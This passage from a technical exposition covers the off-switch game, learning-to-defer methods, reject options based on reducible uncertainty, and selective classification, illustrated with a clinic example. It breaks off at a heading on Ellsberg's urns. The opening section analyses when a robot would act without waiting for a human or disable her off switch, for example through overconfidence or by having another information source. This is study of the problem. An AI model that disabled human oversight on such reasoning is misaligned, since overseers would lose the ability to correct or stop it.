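In this formula, E[·] means the robot's expectation, not the reducible uncertainty E. As in Good's theorem, the gain is never negative, because the human's choice reveals whether U is positive or negative. For example, suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of a utility of 4 and a 30% chance of −6. Acting at once has an expected utility of 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. If the robot waits, the human allows the plan only if its utility is positive, so the expected utility is 2.8, a gain of 1.8.

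If the human knew no more about U than the robot does, she would also judge the plan by its mean of 1 and let it go ahead, so the robot would gain nothing by asking. The gain is also zero if the robot is certain whether U is positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that cannot learn more about its goals can replace its uncertainty about them with an average, just as a clinic that cannot run tests can use the posterior predictive. This assumption fails when an informed person controls an off switch, because the robot can learn about U from her decision.

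One objection to waiting for the human's decision is that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. The table shows the robot's expected gain from waiting when the human makes the wrong choice at the stated rate, which is the same for good and bad plans.

| Human error rate | Robot 70% sure that the plan is good | Robot 97% sure that the plan is good |
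|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1.34 | −0.23 |
| 40% | −0.04 | −1.44 |

As the robot becomes more confident, the human must be more reliable for waiting to be worthwhile. At 70% confidence, the robot should wait if she errs less than about 39% of the time. At 97% confidence, it should wait only if she errs less than about 4% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

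Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human permits an action of utility U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The subtracted term is the loss the robot would expect if overrulings were random. The other term is positive if the human is, on average, more likely to permit better actions. For a perfectly rational human and μ = 1, the gain is 0.083 when σ = 1 and 0.396 when σ = 2.

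Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, which favours their argument more than an equal error rate for every decision would. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that must estimate the human's utilities from preferences she communicates. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch enabled, but it may disable the switch even when uncertain. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI systems on learning methods that do not account for uncertainty.

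A harder objection is that the robot calculates the gain from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose it is 97% sure that its plan is good when the evidence supports only 70%, and that the human errs 10% of the time. The robot expects to lose 0.23 by waiting, so it acts without asking, although at 70% the expected gain from waiting is 1.34. Building uncertainty into the robot therefore protects people only if that uncertainty covers the ways the robot could be wrong. A robot that assigns zero probability to the true objective may become more confident in a false one as it learns.

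Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making it more doubtful than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, use that source to learn about U, and then decide for itself. In the example with 70% confidence and no human error, a source that revealed U without reducing the payoff would also be worth 1.8, so the robot would have no reason to prefer the human's veto.

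## Deferring to a human expert

In the off-switch game, waiting for the human's decision helps the robot only if the human has better information about the plan than the robot has. Similarly, passing a patient to a doctor helps a clinic only if the doctor is likely to make a better decision for that patient than the model would, and better by enough to justify the doctor's time.

### The deferral rule

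Let h be the doctor's decision, r_h(x) its expected loss on cases with input x, and c her fee. If the model answers, the lowest expected loss it can achieve is the total uncertainty T. As with the fixed-cost rule, each case can be treated separately:

defer if T(x, D) > r_h(x) + c, otherwise answer

The system has to choose before the doctor sees the patient, so r_h(x) is an average over everything she might find.

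Suppose the doctor's fee is 0.1. She can read patient B's gene, but knows nothing about A or C that the model does not.

| Patient | Expected loss if the model answers | Doctor's expected loss | Doctor's loss plus fee | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.433 | Model answers |
| B | 0.333 | 0 | 0.100 | Defer |
| C | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.433 | Model answers |

Even a specialist who knew which of C's two models was right would not change the last row, since both favour a response.

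The model should therefore defer when this doctor can reduce the doubt, whether or not more training data would. Thousands of records from other patients would not reveal B's genotype, but the doctor can read it. In other cases, more data would help but the doctor would not. Suppose patient H has a rare condition, and two equally plausible models put her chance of responding at 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the model predicts a response and is wrong 40% of the time, an expected loss of 0.4. A large trial would show which model is right and lower the expected loss to 0.2. A doctor who has read only the same few case reports would also be wrong 40% of the time, so deferring to her has an expected loss of 0.5 with the fee. Deferring instead to a colleague who has treated hundreds of such patients lowers this to 0.3, so the model should defer to that colleague.

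A model's estimate of its own reducible uncertainty can be zero even for the patients a doctor would help most. If the clinic's models leave out B's gene, her calculated E can be zero, like A's, even though a doctor who can read the gene would make no mistakes. A rule that defers only when E is high would not refer patients like her to the doctor.

It also matters whether the doctor's decision is final. If she read the gene correctly only 60% of the time, deferring to her would raise the expected loss to 0.4 before the fee. A clinic that instead treated her reading as evidence would be worse off only by the fee.

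### Training a model to defer

Usually nobody knows r_h(x), so developers estimate it from past cases that record the input, the outcome and the expert's decision. A simple method trains one network to predict the outcome and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then gives each case to the first network or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, accept that this method finds the best rule if the data are unlimited and the networks are flexible enough. Its weakness is that developers train the first network on all cases, including those that the expert will handle.

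For example, suppose 60% of patients have a common condition that the doctor always judges correctly, and 40% have a rare one. The available models are too simple to fit both conditions well.

| Model | Error rate, common condition | Error rate, rare condition | Error rate over all patients | Error rate if the doctor takes the common condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
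| Specialised | 45% | 5% | 29% | 2% |

Training on all patients selects the compromise model, but the specialised one makes a better partner for the doctor.

Madras and colleagues address this by training the prediction and the decision to pass together. For each case, the network outputs a prediction and a probability π of passing, and its loss is

(1 − π) · ℓ(y, model's prediction) + π · ℓ(y, h)

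plus any fee for passing. Training can then select the specialised model, since errors on patients whom the doctor will see no longer count. The network controls only one of the two decision-makers and has to adapt to the other as it is.

Mozannar and Sontag show that a version of this loss for several classes can give the wrong rule. It scores the model with a logarithmic loss and the expert with a 0-1 loss, which are not comparable. A network that minimizes this loss defers whenever the entropy of the outcome, measured with natural logarithms, exceeds the expert's probability of error. For patient A the entropy is 0.637, so the network would defer to a doctor who is wrong half the time, although its own prediction is wrong only a third of the time. In an experiment on images, the network instead learned never to defer, because the model's loss on the training images fell towards zero while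 the expert's stayed the same.

Their alternative treats "defer" as one more class. The network assigns each option i a share q_i, and the shares sum to one. If c_i is the loss from option i on a training case, fee included, and c_max is the largest of these losses, the training loss is

− Σ_i (c_max − c_i) · log q_i

Options with lower losses have larger weights, so training raises their shares. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, the largest share goes to the option with the lowest expected loss. Researchers call this property consistency. With the doctor's fee at 0.1, and assuming that she predicts a response for A, the shares would settle at these values:

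| Patient | Predict a response | Predict no response | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The network answers for A and defers B, as the rule requires. The loss uses only the outcomes and the expert's record, which show where the expert does better but not why, so it does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The new method's advantage over the two-network method was largest when data were scarce. With a simulated expert who recognised five of ten image classes perfectly and guessed on the rest, the new method was 70.1% accurate after training on 2,000 images, compared with 62.3% for the two-network method. In a test based on real people's labels, where a randomly chosen person was right about 95.2% of the time, the new method reached 96.3% and the two-network method 95.1%. However, the new method left 52% of the images to the model, compared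 with 79% for the two-network method. The experiment included no penalty for using a person's time. With a penalty above about 0.04 of an error for each image sent to a person, the two-network results would have had the lower total loss, although retraining with the penalty included could change this.

Combining a model with an expert can also make error rates more unequal between groups. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was right 90% of the time, whether or not a tweet was in African-American English. The gap between the two groups' false-positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert alone, but 0.449 for the two-network system that combined them. The gap for their own method was not significantly smaller than for that system.

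Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it may seem because it assumes an unrestricted model. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain that training with the "defer" class can fail to find a model that would combine perfectly with the expert, even when the limited set of models under consideration contains one. They construct losses for deferring to several experts that avoid this failure and, in at least one case, are also consistent.

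### Testing whether experts add information

Before building such a system, a hospital might want to know whether its doctors have useful information that the model lacks. Comparing error rates is not enough to tell, because a doctor might combine information poorly and make more mistakes than the model, yet still notice something that the records omit.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test and applied it to physicians' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The standard risk score for the condition, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, uses nine characteristics such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. A decision counted as correct if the physician admitted a patient who later had an adverse outcome or discharged one who did not. Adverse outcomes were urgent treatment to stop the bleeding,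 death within 30 days, and readmission within 30 days of discharge.

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome whom the rule admits | Patients without one whom the rule discharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

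The physicians were less accurate overall than a simple threshold. Alur and colleagues tested whether they had additional information by pairing patients with identical values for all nine characteristics. If physicians used nothing else, swapping the decisions within a pair should add errors about as often as it removed them. In 44 of 1,000 identical pairs, the physicians had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. They had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome in 42 of those pairs, so swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed them in 2. Random swaps almost never produced a result as good as the physicians' actual decisions (p < 0.001).

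One possible source of this advantage is that physicians can ask patients about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score. The study did not divide the score's uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, but its result concerns uncertainty that physicians could partly resolve and that additional records of the same nine characteristics, however many, would not remove.

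A weakness of the test is that the decision can affect the outcome. Urgent treatment in hospital counts as an adverse outcome, and only admitted patients can receive it. Alur and colleagues argue that this matters less here because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment, and because readmissions reveal many of the patients physicians wrongly discharged. The test also shows only that physicians have some extra information. Because 86% of patients were admitted, both patients in most pairs received the same decision, so those pairs could not contribute.

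*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) turns the idea into a prediction method. The method groups cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart, then fits a separate relation between the expert's predictions and the outcomes in each group. Among patients like B, the doctor's predictions would track the outcomes closely. Among patients like A, they would not, so the method would give all of these patients about the same probability whatever the doctor predicted.

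### When the expert's information changes the decision

Extra information is worth a fee only if it might change what the clinic does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, raise this objection to audits like the one by Alur and colleagues. They measure the value of consulting an expert as the expected regret from keeping the model's original decision after hearing her opinion, which equals the value of information.

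They tested the objection on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists and five conditions, for 25 combinations in all. For each radiologist, the majority view of the other four served as the right answer. Within each combination, they checked whether the radiologist's opinion had the most decision value in the cases where it improved the forecast most. When detecting a condition and ruling it out were equally important, the two measures were positively correlated in all 25 combinations, with an average correlation of 0.48. When detecting a condition counted five times as much, the average correlation was −0.05. When ruling it out counted five times as much, the radiologist's opinion had no decision value in 18 of the 25 combinations. On average, consulting the radiologist had no estimated value in 97.4% of the cases where model and radiologist disagreed most.

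The researchers then used several methods to choose 10% of cases for review. The table shows each method's average gain in reward per case, compared with no review.

| Cases ranked for review by | Equal weights | Detection counts five times | Ruling out counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of consulting the reader | 0.0883 | 0.0999 | 0.0025 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.0743 | 0.0965 | 0.0031 |
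| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.0743 | 0.0768 | 0.0000 |
| Information the reader is likely to add | 0.0455 | 0.0610 | 0.0000 |
| Chance | 0.0392 | 0.0534 | 0.0007 |

With equal weights, ranking cases by the reader's estimated effect on the decision gave clearly better results than ranking them by the model's uncertainty alone. It added little to a simple measure of each case's distance from the threshold when the other weights were used. None of the rankings separated reducible from irreducible uncertainty. Entropy measures the total of the two, and the first ranking directly estimates what the reader would change.

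Because the other radiologists' views defined the right answer, a reader got credit for agreeing with colleagues even if they were all mistaken. The estimated value is also sensitive to errors in the probabilities. In a simulation where consulting was never worthwhile, moderately distorting the probabilities after the expert's opinion made consulting look worthwhile in 23% to 40% of cases. The estimate is also an upper limit, because whoever receives the opinion may not use it well. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together often do no better than the better of the two alone.

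### Several experts and few labels

When several experts are available, the system should compare its own expected loss with r_h(x) + c for each expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice of what information to buy for the expert. For patient B, suppose a general practitioner charges 0.03 and cannot read the gene, but a laboratory report for another 0.05 would give him her genotype. His expected loss, including fees, is 0.363 without the report and 0.08 with it. The report moves him from the worst choice to the best, ahead of the doctor who reads the gene herself for 0.1.

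Montreuil and colleagues prove that a natural way to train a system to make both choices, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, can lead it to select the wrong expert. In their example, the first expert has a total cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The first expert without advice is the best option. But the product loss gives the first expert a score of 0.60 and the second a score of 0.40, where lower is better, because it counts the first expert's high cost with advice even though the system would never choose that option.

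Expert labels are often the scarcest resource, yet standard training queries every expert on every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that queries at most one expert per example. It keeps the routing rules that still fit the data and picks an expert at random. The more those rules disagree about deferring to that expert, the more likely the algorithm is to request the expert's answer. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries. The method resembles active learning, except that the true outcome is already known and the queries reduce uncertainty about the experts.

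In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) decide when to defer using conformal prediction, without training a deferral rule. Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. The model answers if the set has one label, and if it has several, the case goes to the expert who has been most accurate at telling those labels apart. When data were scarce, the method was more accurate than trained deferral systems and needed 8.7% as many expert labels.

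The method chooses well among experts but does not check whether any of them would do better than the model. At a high coverage rate, the prediction sets for patients A and B would each contain both outcomes, so the system would defer both cases. The set can also help the expert who receives the case. Bary and colleagues report that Straitouri and colleagues (2023) found experts more accurate when they had to choose from the model's set than when they could choose outside it.

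### Queues and changing experts

Deferring to an expert carries a higher penalty when other cases are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers questions or sends them to a queue for experts, who are assumed to be always right. The total penalty for deferring includes the review itself and the extra delay for every later case. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts complete a review in 35% of rounds.

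These figures determine when the system should defer on the last question in a run. If the queue is empty, it should defer to the experts when the model's chance of being right is below 69%. The threshold falls to 61% with one question waiting and to 35% with four. If the model has a two-thirds chance of being right, the system should therefore defer when the queue is empty but let the model answer when one question is waiting.

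The system must also estimate how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it gets the right answer only when it defers. If early results make the model look too accurate at some level, the system stops deferring there and gets no more data to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a lower bound on accuracy instead of the observed average. In a run of 100,000 questions, a confidence level with 8 right answers out of 10 reviewed has a lower bound of about 0.10, while one with 800 out of 1,000 has a bound of about 0.73. With an empty queue at the end of the run, the system would defer at the first level and answer at the second, although the observed accuracy is 80% at both.

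Reducible uncertainty affects deferral here because the result of one review improves later decisions. This uncertainty is about how accurate the model is at a given confidence level, and the method does not split the uncertainty about each individual answer. Learning was especially valuable on a set of medical exam questions, where the model's confidence was a poor predictor of whether it was right. A system that treated the confidence scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method.

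Experts' accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. When accuracy changes like this, r_h(x) in the deferral rule depends on the time as well as the input. Mou and colleagues train a network that accounts for the expert's recent results and compare it with ordinary learning to defer, which assumes constant accuracy.

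The researchers first simulated experts using the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled images. The new method raised the system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When they replayed the same people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers per person. On chest X-rays, with a simulated expert, a standard measure of how well the system ranked patients rose from 0.792 to 0.836. The researchers had exaggerated the decline in that expert's performance over the working week to make the methods easier to compare. Like ordinary learning to defer, the method compares total chances of error and does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

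Most of the gain came from what the network had learned in training about how experts' accuracy usually declines. Withholding all feedback on the image experts' recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points when the experts followed that pattern. Feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But the system gets an expert's results only on the cases it defers to her, so if it stops deferring to her when she is tired, it cannot detect her recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check whether she has recovered.

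## Refusing only where knowledge is missing

The deferral rule compares the model's expected loss, T, with the doctor's. Suppose the doctor knows which candidate model is right for each patient but cannot predict chance outcomes. Her expected loss is then A, the irreducible part of T. If her fee is δ, the clinic should defer when T > A + δ, which is the same as E > δ. Only the reducible uncertainty E matters here, because it is the only part such an expert can remove.

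Franc and Paplham get the same rule without an expert by changing the loss that the model minimises. They call the result the epistemic reject option.

### Charging for regret

An ordinary loss function charges for every error, including those that nobody could have avoided. Franc and Paplham subtract the loss of an informed forecaster, who knows θ and makes the best prediction a_θ:

loss = ℓ(y, a) − ℓ(y, a_θ) if a is a prediction, and δ if a is "abstain"

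This difference, the regret, can be negative in a single case. For example, the model predicts that patient H will respond because her two candidate models give an average probability of 0.6. If the correct candidate is the one that gives her a 0.3 chance, the informed forecaster predicts no response. If H does respond, the model is right, the informed forecaster is wrong, and the regret is −1. On average, the informed forecaster does at least as well as the model, and H's expected regret is 0.2.

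The proof that the best policy is to abstain when E exceeds δ has two steps. First, fix the set of cases that the model answers. The informed forecaster's loss does not depend on what the model predicts, so the prediction with the lowest expected regret is the ordinary Bayes prediction. Second, choose which cases to answer. With s(x) equal to 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal, each input contributes

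s(x) · E(x, D) + (1 − s(x)) · δ

As in the derivation of Chow's rule, the sum is smallest when the model treats each input separately:

answer if E(x, D) ≤ δ, otherwise abstain

The table compares the two rules for the three patients under 0-1 loss.

| Patient | T | E | Total rule, ε = 0.35 | Total rule, ε = 0.2 | Regret rule, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0 | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
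| B | 0.333 | 0.333 | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| C | 0.333 | 0 | Answer | Refuse | Answer |

No value of ε would make the total rule refuse B and answer the other two, since all three have the same T.

### A line with uneven noise

Franc and Paplham illustrate the difference with a regression problem. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so most of them lie between −2 and 2. The outcome is 0.5x + 1 plus random noise with variance

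v(x) = 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)²

The noise therefore grows from left to right over the range of the data. The learner knows v(x) but must estimate the slope and intercept from ten training points. Under squared error, A is v(x), and E is the variance of her belief about the line's height at x. E is small near the training points and grows with distance from them.

The table gives rough values for a typical sample, assuming a weak prior.

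| Input x | Noise variance (A) | E with 10 points | E with 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.74 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| −1.5 | 1.79 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 2.66 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 4.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

Franc and Paplham set ε = 2 for the total rule and δ = 1 for the regret rule. With these ten points, the regret rule answers at −1.5 and 0, in the middle of the data, and refuses at −4 and 2. The total rule refuses at all four inputs. With 100 points, the regret rule answers at all four, while the total rule answers only at −4 and −1.5. The noise alone exceeds 2 for every x above about −1.1, and 87% of the inputs lie in that range, so the total rule will refuse those inputs however much data the learner collects.

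In a simulation with cubic curves instead of lines, Franc and Paplham averaged results over 3,000 trials at each of several training-set sizes. The regret rule had the lowest average regret at every size. The total rule did almost as well when data were scarce, because E then made up most of T, but with more data it came to rank inputs by their noise. They scored the rules by regret, which only the regret rule is designed to minimise, and the learner could calculate her posterior exactly. They leave realistic problems, where the posterior needs heavy approximation, to later work.

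### Answering only where all hypotheses agree

The idea of refusing where the data leave the answer open is older than the regret formulation. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analyse a learner that has no prior and must never give a wrong answer. They assume that the labels contain no noise and that some hypothesis in a known class labels every input correctly. The learner discards every hypothesis that mislabels a training example, answers where all the remaining hypotheses agree, and refuses everywhere else.

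The right hypothesis is never ruled out, so every answer is certain to be correct, whatever the distribution of the inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other method with this guarantee can answer more often. If a learner answers an input on which two remaining hypotheses disagree, the hypothesis its answer contradicts could be the right one.

The remaining question is how often the learner refuses. For a class of n hypotheses and m training examples, with probability at least 1 − q,

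coverage ≥ 1 − (n · ln 2 + ln(1/q)) / m

With 20 hypotheses and q = 0.05, the learner answers at least 83% of inputs after 100 examples and 98% after 1,000. An infinite class may have no such guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the inputs lie on two facing arcs and a straight line between the arcs separates the classes. Between any two neighbouring training points, the arc bulges towards the other class, and some line that fits the data cuts off the bulge. The lines that fit the data therefore agree only on the training points, and coverage is zero for any finite sample. El-Yaniv and Wiener obtain useful guarantees for straight lines on less awkward distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians.

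Without noise, A is zero and T equals E, so the total rule and the regret rule are the same. If a prior gives every hypothesis in a finite class positive weight, the agreement rule is equivalent to both rules with a threshold of zero. Under the agreement rule, a single dissenting hypothesis is enough for a refusal, however implausible it is. With two possible labels and a threshold of 0.1, a Bayesian would also answer when the dissenting hypotheses have a combined weight of up to 0.1.

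The method fails if two patients with identical records have different outcomes, since no hypothesis can then fit the data. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, extend it to noisy labels. Their learner keeps every hypothesis whose training error is within a set margin of the lowest, and answers only where all of these agree. With high probability, each answer then matches that of the best hypothesis in the class, so the learner has zero regret relative to that hypothesis. Its answers can still be wrong. For example, it could predict that every patient like A will respond and be wrong about a third of them.

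The noisy version also needs a large margin. For straight lines in two dimensions, with 10,000 examples and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives a margin of about 32 percentage points, so a line that misclassifies 35% of the examples would still be a candidate alongside one that misclassifies 5%. Because the exact method is hard to compute, Wiener and El-Yaniv tested an approximation on medical data. It fits the best classifier twice, forcing it to give the new case one label and then the other, and refuses if the two fits are about equally good. The approximation consistently did better than refusing the cases closest to the decision boundary.

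### Knows what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, designed a similar framework for agents that choose where to gather experience. In one example, an agent repeatedly walks through a network whose edges have unknown costs. It first takes a route that costs 13 and estimates the edge costs from what it has seen. Under those estimates, another route costs 14, so the agent never tries it, although its true cost is 12. An agent that could tell which costs its data had not determined would have tried the other route.

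In the framework, an adversary picks the true function from a known class and presents inputs in any order. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within a set tolerance of the truth or reply "I don't know". If it replies "I don't know", it then observes the outcome. A single inaccurate answer makes the run a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a set limit and the total number of "I don't know" replies below a fixed bound. Because the inputs need not come from a fixed distribution, the guarantee bounds this total rather than coverage.

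If the class is finite and there is no noise, the learner can again answer only where the surviving hypotheses agree. Each refusal eliminates at least one hypothesis, so n hypotheses allow at most n − 1 refusals. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner predicting fights refuses at most 89 times. Memorising the result for each group of patrons could take 1,024 refusals.

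The framework also allows noisy outcomes if the answer is a probability. To learn a coin's chance of heads within 0.05, with a failure probability of 5%, the learner refuses to answer for the first 738 tosses, observes them, and then reports the share that came up heads. It never refuses again, although each toss remains as unpredictable as before. The learner would handle patients like A the same way, refusing to answer for the first 738 and giving the rest a probability of about 2/3.

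Like the noise-free method, this guarantee requires the true function to be in the class, and Li and colleagues leave the case where it isn't as an open problem. Forbidding mistakes can also force a learner to refuse a huge number of times. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider a class in which exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs is positive. A learner that must never be wrong may have to refuse 2ⁿ − 1 times, whereas one that answers "negative" until corrected makes only one mistake.

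A learner allowed k mistakes needs at most (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)) refusals for any class of N hypotheses. For a million hypotheses, the bound falls from 1,000,000 refusals with no mistakes allowed to 2,000 with one and 300 with two. The learner refuses only when a sizeable minority of hypotheses disagrees with the majority, so each refusal eliminates many hypotheses. When the minority is small, the learner answers with the majority, and if that answer is wrong, only the minority remains.

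### Whether to answer a coin flip

The case for the regret rule is strongest when the model outputs probabilities. If everyone who knows the condition agrees that patient A has a 2/3 chance of responding, a model that outputs "2/3" gives the doctor all there is to know. The doctor can use that number to apply Chow's rule with her own losses, but a refusal would withhold it. If the model outputs only "response", she cannot apply the rule.

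Refusals are also easier to interpret under the regret rule. A refusal means that a learner who knew the right model would be expected to do noticeably better. In the regression example, a developer who saw the total rule refuse nine inputs in ten could not tell whether to collect more data or accept the noise. The inputs refused under the regret rule are not necessarily the best ones to label next, though. A rare input can have high regret, yet labelling it may do little to improve predictions for other inputs. In a benchmark by Paplhám and colleagues, even the true regret was generally a worse guide to labelling than standard scores.

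The main objection to the regret rule is that it has the model answer a 50-50 case however harmful an error would be, even though unavoidable errors harm patients as much as avoidable ones. If every model gives a patient a 1/2 chance of responding, E is zero. Multiplying the losses by 1,000 raises T from 0.5 to 500 but leaves E at zero, so the model answers at any δ.

The regret rule can also make a model abstain less often when it has less information. If the clinic removed the gene from its models, patient B's E would fall to zero and the model would stop abstaining in her case.

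*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) provides evidence against using E alone. In its tests of language models that could decline to answer, ranking by total uncertainty gave a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve than ranking by either part alone on every dataset. The tests scored the rankings by errors, which favours the total, while Franc and Paplham's simulation scored them by regret, which favours E. Neither result can show whether an organisation should care about errors or regret.

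### Limits on both risk and regret

Paplhám and colleagues show how to take account of both. Suppose a clinic wants to answer as many cases as possible while keeping two averages over the answered cases within limits: the loss, at most r, and the regret, at most γ. They prove that the best policy has the form

answer if (1 − λ) · A + λ · E ≤ τ, with λ between 1/2 and 1

The proof puts a price on each limit. Let u be the price of a unit of loss and w the price of a unit of regret, neither of them negative. Answering a case is worthwhile if u · T + w · E is at most some value c, which is the same for every case. Since T = A + E, this condition is

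u · A + (u + w) · E ≤ c

Dividing by 2u + w makes the two weights sum to one and gives λ = (u + w)/(2u + w). Reducible uncertainty counts towards both limits, while irreducible uncertainty counts only towards the limit on loss, so E never has the smaller weight. If the limit on regret has no effect, w is zero, λ is 1/2 and the policy is the total rule. If the limit on loss has no effect, u is zero, λ is 1 and the policy is the regret rule. At λ = 2/3, the policy gives avoidable loss twice the weight of unavoidable loss.

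The table gives the score for three patients under 0-1 loss. Patient C has the same scores as A.

| λ | Patient A | Patient B | Patient H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.200 |

The total rule ranks A and B equally, while any λ above 1/2 means refusing B before A. At λ = 0.5 the clinic should refuse H before B, because her total uncertainty is higher. Above 0.6 it should refuse B before H. For any λ below 1, a patient like A also has a positive score, so a large enough loss will lead to a refusal.

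An example with three equally large groups of patients shows how the weighting can help. Two groups have well-studied conditions, with response rates of 90% and 60%. Patients in the third respond only if they carry a particular gene variant, which 80% of them do, but they haven't been tested for it. The clinic wants an average loss of at most 0.2 and an average regret of at most 0.05.

| Group | A | E | Score at λ = 2/3 | Share answered |
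|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well studied, 90% respond | 0.1 | 0 | 0.033 | All |
| Well studied, 60% respond | 0.4 | 0 | 0.133 | Half |
| Untested gene, 80% carry it | 0 | 0.2 | 0.133 | Half |

This policy meets both limits exactly and answers 67% of patients. If the clinic ranked patients by total uncertainty, it would answer the gene group second and reach the limit on regret at 44% coverage. If it ranked them by E, it would answer the 60% group second and reach the limit on loss at 50% coverage. When the policy answers only half of a group, it has to choose those patients at random because all members of the group have identical scores. Paplhám and colleagues' theorem assumes there are no such ties, but they note that ties can arise under 0-1 loss, where the regret is zero whenever the model makes the best prediction.

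They also compare the two extremes in a one-dimensional regression problem where every quantity is known. The true curve oscillates quickly with little noise on the left and changes slowly with a lot of noise on the right. When each rule refuses 20% of inputs, the total rule refuses inputs in the noisy region, and the regret rule refuses inputs where the fitted curve is wrong. Only about 8% of inputs are refused by both.

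A clinic still needs a reason to limit regret separately from loss. It might be accountable for avoidable mistakes in particular, or its refusals might lead to a test that resolves reducible uncertainty. If they lead to a test, the clinic could use the deferral rule to compare the actual costs and would not need to choose λ.

The theorem uses the true values of A and E, which the clinic doesn't know. The true regret from predicting a response for patient B is 0 if she carries the variant and 1 if she does not, so a model with a perfect score would refuse only for non-carriers. The clinic can calculate only the average regret under its posterior, 1/3, and has to treat all patients like B the same way. That average also depends on the prior. If the clinic wrongly believed that 97% of patients like B were carriers, E would be 0.03, and at δ = 0.1 the model would answer for all of them and be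 wrong for a third of them.

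## Deciding when no single prior is trusted

The calculations so far have assumed that patient B has a 2/3 chance of carrying the gene variant. Suppose instead that surveys disagree, and the clinic thinks the share of carriers among patients like her could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. Patient A's 2/3 chance of responding is still based on plenty of past cases. A clinic that had to choose one prior might use 2/3 for B and treat the two patients alike. Decision theorists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty that a decision-maker cannot or will not express as one probability distribution, and some argue that it justifies more caution about B.

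### Ellsberg's urns

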